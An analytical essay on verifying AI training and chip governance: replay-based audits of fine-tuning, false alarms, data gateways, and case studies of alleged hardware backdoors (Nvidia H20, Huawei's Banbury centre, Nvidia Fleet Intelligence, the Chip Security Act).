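Training is harder to repeat because each step builds on the one before. *ReplayAudit* (2026) presents a way to check fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The company doing the training seals a record of each step and saves the model's state at intervals. The auditor chooses which steps to check only after this is done, so the company can't know in advance which records will be checked. If the company saves the state every ten steps, an auditor who picks step 57 restores the state saved after step 50 and repeats steps 51 to 57. Checking a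 training run on tens of thousands of chips this way would need far more hardware in the auditing environment.

Even a careful system will raise false alarms. A mismatch can come from cheating, a random memory error or a mistake in the checking software, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which. Suppose 0.1% of an honest operator's work fails to repeat exactly. Then 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one mismatch, the same chance as for an operator that misreports 0.1% of its work. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) examines AI systems whose outputs vary from run to run. For these systems, repeating a step can show that a recorded output is close enough to a fresh one, but not that the step produced it. Alimoğlu treats the result as diagnostic information rather than a final judgment.

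False alarms also threaten the operator's secrets, because an investigation is likely to require more data than a routine check. A dishonest verifier could trigger an investigation by making its own processors report mismatches. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical false alarms and to agree in advance on steps of increasing disclosure, which must end with a decision on whether the cause was technical error or malice. The working paper does not specify those steps. An operator should insist that the first ones reveal very little, for example by repeating the disputed computation on new hardware inside the auditing environment.

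Cankaya and colleagues have so far tested the gateway only in a software simulation, which ran at about 39 million bits per second, some 2,500 times slower than a single fast link. Most of the parts already exist separately. Other researchers have built a device that cleans headers at 100 billion bits per second, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of configurable chips to record its network traffic. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. But nobody has shown that the parts still protect secrets when each side attacks the other's equipment, and Cankaya and colleagues say that raising the alarm securely when the processors disagree is still an unsolved problem.

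### Sending a chip's own reports through the gateway

The same protection can apply to a meter or licence circuit inside an AI chip. If the operator's gateway is the only way for data to leave the site, the chip's report has to pass through it. The operator can then limit what the report carries without first proving that the chip contains no hidden transmitter.

This works only if the operator can read and predict the report, so any encryption should happen after the gateway. The main version of Petrie's off-switch is a poor fit for a gateway because the operator can't recompute the chip's random numbers. The version that uses counters would fit much better. Location checks need special treatment because they depend on fast replies.

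The governance function also shouldn't be able to influence the model's answers, because a gateway that inspects only reports won't detect signals hidden in answers to customers. A meter that only reads counters is therefore safer than a guarantee processor that all the chip's data pass through. If an agreement needs a guarantee processor, the operator would have to re-time the answers to customers and rerun samples of them on other hardware.

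The gateway can't show that a chip's report is true, but the verifier can compare the report with the gateway's hashes. If a meter reports 10^25 operations for a month, but the work in the operator's sealed records accounts for only half of that, either the meter is wrong or the operator has left work out of the records.

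## How buyers and governments have tested claims of no backdoor

No two rival states have yet put a governance device behind a gateway that both check. But governments and companies have had to decide whether to trust hardware from suppliers they suspected of spying, and those disputes show how much each kind of evidence can settle.

### The H20 summons

Nvidia designed the H20 AI chip for the Chinese market, reducing its performance to meet US export rules. In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the chip. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could track users' locations or be shut down remotely. The Trump administration had lifted a restriction on selling the H20 to China weeks earlier.

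Nvidia strongly denied that its chips had back doors. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, which argued that such features would help hackers and hostile states. Neither Nvidia nor the regulator gave outsiders anything to test. The regulator based its public case on what Americans had said about tracking, not on a message captured from a chip or a circuit found inside one.

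The two allegations would have needed different tests. CSIS points out that advanced AI chips have no network connection of their own, so a location report would have to leave through the buyer's server. A Chinese laboratory could have run some H20s on an isolated network for several months, recorded every outgoing packet and tried to account for each one. Finding even one hidden location report would have been strong evidence for the regulator, but finding none would have been weaker evidence for Nvidia, because a chip might report only after it received a trigger.

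A remote shutdown is harder to rule out because the chip can receive the command without sending anything. Cutting the network connection would block the command, but a hidden timer could still shut down the chip. Nvidia could have let Chinese engineers compile its firmware from source and open a random sample of chips. That would have made many kinds of back door less likely, but it would also have revealed trade secrets to engineers from a rival state. An H20 is also too complex for anyone to inspect fully.

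The dispute ended without a technical verdict, and sales stayed low. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales in the quarter to April 2025, before the US restriction took full effect, but only about $50 million in the quarter to October, when the US government was allowing sales again. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. The Chinese government was also promoting domestic chips, so the fall in sales doesn't show that buyers believed the accusation. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia now tells investors not to expect any revenue from China, although less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion there last quarter.

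### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

British inspectors had much more access to Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment used in many British networks. In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, England. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but its few dozen staff held British security clearances and worked with GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. They could read Huawei's source code and test its equipment.

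In 2013 a parliamentary committee objected that this arrangement came close to letting Huawei police itself. The government responded by creating an oversight board, with members from government, the telecoms companies and Huawei. The board published an annual report and had auditors check that the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

The staff had to find out whether the source code they read was the code running in British networks. They needed reproducible builds to do this, but Huawei's development process wasn't designed for them. In 2019, more than eight years after the centre opened, the board reported that a trial on a few products had exposed wider flaws in how Huawei built its software. Until Huawei fixed them, nobody could be confident that the reviewed source exactly matched the installed binaries.

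The code was also hard to review. In one product, the centre found 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, along with hundreds of partial copies. When someone discovers a flaw in OpenSSL, an engineer has to find and repair every affected copy. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British telecoms companies in 2018.

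The National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's cybersecurity branch, said it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused these defects and blamed poor engineering. That judgment did not establish that the equipment had no back door. A programming mistake can give an intruder the same access as a deliberate back door, and a programmer could disguise a back door as a mistake. The more accidental flaws a product has, the less a reviewer can conclude about intent from finding another.

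In 2018 and 2019, the board therefore offered only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks. Its reports still gave telecoms companies specific faults to fix and the government a reason to doubt future products. But they couldn't show whether Huawei's equipment was spying on people, which was what most wanted to know.

In July 2020 the government banned telecoms companies from buying new Huawei equipment for 5G networks after the end of that year, and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. This final decision didn't depend on finding a back door either. New American sanctions had cut Huawei off from its usual chip suppliers, and the National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it could no longer vouch for products built from replacement parts. So evidence about a device can lose much of its value when the supply chain changes, even if the inspectors did their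 work well.

### Nvidia's fleet-monitoring software

In December 2025, five months after the H20 summons, Nvidia announced software that can show where its chips are. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking & Smuggling* (2025) reported that Nvidia again denied having a kill switch. The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, supports the American experts' claim that tracking was technically possible. But unlike a back door, it is knowingly installed by the chip's owner.

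Nvidia describes a small program, called an agent, that runs on each server and sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia operates. The service monitors:

- power use and temperature
- how busy the chips are, and how much they use their memory and the links between them
- memory errors and other faults
- the versions and settings of drivers and firmware

Nvidia's location verification service estimates a GPU's location from server readings and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to the research centre CSET, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not always from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the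 strait.

The software was optional at first. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require *neoclouds*, companies that rent out AI chips, to use it if they are based outside the United States. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that its identity and location records are used in audits by the US Commerce Department. A neocloud therefore has to consider what both Nvidia and the US government receive.

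Outsiders can inspect part of the system. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code and says the agent only reads data and never changes the server's settings. A customer can also have the agent write sample output to a local file. This is much better for the operator than a sealed device that sends encrypted messages, because an engineer can see which fields the agent collects before it sends any data. But the customer can't see what Nvidia's cloud service does with the readings.

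The service also checks the chips' firmware, daily or on demand. The chip signs measurements of its firmware and settings, and Nvidia's servers compare them with reference values that Nvidia produced when it built the firmware. A pass is good evidence that nobody has tampered with the firmware since Nvidia released it. But Nvidia writes the firmware, supplies the reference values and judges the result, so a back door that Nvidia itself put in the firmware would pass. The check works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and not on the older H20.

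The readings go well beyond identity and location. They resemble those Rahman and Tajdari used to detect training and Chaudhuri and colleagues used to identify models. Nvidia has advised turning telemetry off in security-sensitive uses, but non-US neoclouds will have to use a service whose normal function is to collect it. These neoclouds could reasonably ask Nvidia for a version that sends only a signed identity and the data needed for a location check.

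### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would write some form of tracking into American law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Politico called this a significant endorsement, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal writes that Scott's was the last approval needed and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text or voted on it.

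The bill would allow several kinds of check. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections of data centres, location pings, and attestations, which here are companies' own statements, not messages signed by a chip. Rehman's blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would choose among the options and that one could be enough. Rehman claims no legal expertise but quotes the committee's text at length.

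Each option exposes the operator in a different way. An inspection needs no new circuit or message from the chip, but it lets outsiders into the building. A company's statement reveals and proves the least. Pings would require the chip to signal its location when it comes online, and the operator has to control that outgoing message. If a malicious chip could crash and restart itself, it could choose when to send the message, so an operator should count restarts as well as failed reports.

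Rehman objects that the text specifies only "periodic" inspections. A smuggler who knows the date could bring chips back for the day. Random, unannounced visits would prevent this, but they would also give an honest operator less time to put confidential work out of sight.

Some of the bill's limits directly address buyers' fears. According to CSIS, the 2025 draft covered only data-centre chips and prohibited features that would weaken a chip's cybersecurity or disable it without due process. It also postponed more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down or collecting telemetry, until the government had studied their feasibility. But the draft let the Commerce Department monitor how buyers used chips after export and collect data from exporters. The safeguards CSIS describes mostly limit what the mechanism may do to the chip. An operator would also want a closed list of the data the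 mechanism may send. The March 2026 text still lets the department keep a record of every exported chip's location and user.

The March text allows more time than the original. Exported chips would need a security mechanism within one year of the law taking effect, rather than 180 days. The study of stronger mechanisms would take up to two years, and the department could then take two more to require them. If the bill became law this month, the basic mechanism would be due by December 2027, and the stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030.

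### Is tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to a summary of the interview in Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account.

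Foster's recollection is weak evidence by itself. Nvidia's announcement less than three weeks later is stronger, because a company is unlikely to require its customers to use a location tool that doesn't work at all. But a tool that locates the chips of cooperative customers may fail against smugglers, so the industry can still fairly call it "untested" for that purpose. CSIS adds that major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years, so a short deadline is realistic for software but not for new circuits.

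CSIS also reports critics' worry that smugglers could fool location checks with proxies, private networks or artificial delays. A check that relies on an internet address is easy to fool, but one that measures reply times is harder because delays only make a chip look farther away. The smuggler would have to copy the chip's key to a device in the permitted place.

Foster plans to go further next year with a bill that would require licences to operate advanced AI chips. The chips would have to verify these licences before they could connect. Buyers who worry about remote shutdown would have more reason to object to that bill than to location pings.

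### Smuggling and buyers' trust

The security case for tracking starts with smuggling. CSET considers it indisputable that AI chips are reaching unauthorised countries, including China, though nobody knows how many. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at the Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Export officials can't visit every data centre, but they can at least use failed location checks to decide where to look first.

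Tracking could also be cheap. CSIS estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and that a worldwide network of 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the higher annual figure is about the price of 420 H100s at $30,000 each. CSET judges the cost feasible, though "non-trivial", and recommends combining pings with physical inspections to follow up leads. It suggests letting companies try different methods before the government requires any one.

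CSET also warns that the shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention. Many data centres have no outside connection, and large cloud companies keep some chips switched off, so a missing reply often has an innocent explanation. A correct location also does not show who is using the chip. As CSIS puts it, a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

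Even buyers who don't plan to smuggle chips have reasons for concern. Any component that regularly contacts an outside server gives attackers another way to break in. A foreign government that can require location checks today could demand more data later, once the buyer depends on the chips. CSIS compares the situation to that of the F-35, an American fighter jet that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because they worry about American control through its software. CSIS expects suppliers in Europe and Israel to benefit if buyers see American chips as instruments of American policy.

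Some customers will accept monitoring if it gets them chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) cites Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a base in Malaysia. He said the company would adopt Nvidia's monitoring software if that helped its customers get approval, but complained that customers who had already passed background checks now faced more compliance requirements. His willingness shows how much customers want the chips but gives little evidence of whether they trust the software.

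A narrower report would address part of the buyers' concern without giving up much security. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, wants every exported chip tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to". Naming one of about 195 countries takes 7.6 bits, and a yes or no on whether the chip is in a permitted country takes one bit. CSET wants a certified third party to run the servers, and that party could pass on only the yes or no. Fleet Intelligence currently sends its readings to Nvidia.

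### Who checked and what they could see

| Case | Who checks | What they can examine | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | China's internet regulator | Finished chips and Nvidia's answers | Whether the chips can report their location or shut down on command |
| Huawei | Cleared staff at a centre Huawei paid for | Source code and equipment | In 2019, whether the reviewed code matched the installed code |
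| Fleet Intelligence | Customers check the agent; Nvidia checks the firmware | The agent's source code and output; signed firmware measurements | What the firmware does, and how Nvidia uses the readings |
| Chip Security Act, if passed | The US Commerce Department or those it appoints | Inspections, company statements or pings | Whether a chip in the right place also has a hidden function |

The British staff had the best access of anyone in these cases and reached the least reassuring conclusion. Their reports were credible partly because they criticised Huawei, which paid for the work, and gave details that its engineers could dispute. Huawei would have preferred a short statement that the centre had found no back door, but readers would have learned much less from it.

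The H20 dispute had no comparable body to settle it. China had little reason to accept Nvidia's word, and American officials would have had little reason to accept the Chinese regulator's findings. To avoid the same stalemate over governance hardware, two states would have to agree before installation on who examines the device, what the examiner may see, and which results would oblige the supplier to fix or withdraw it.
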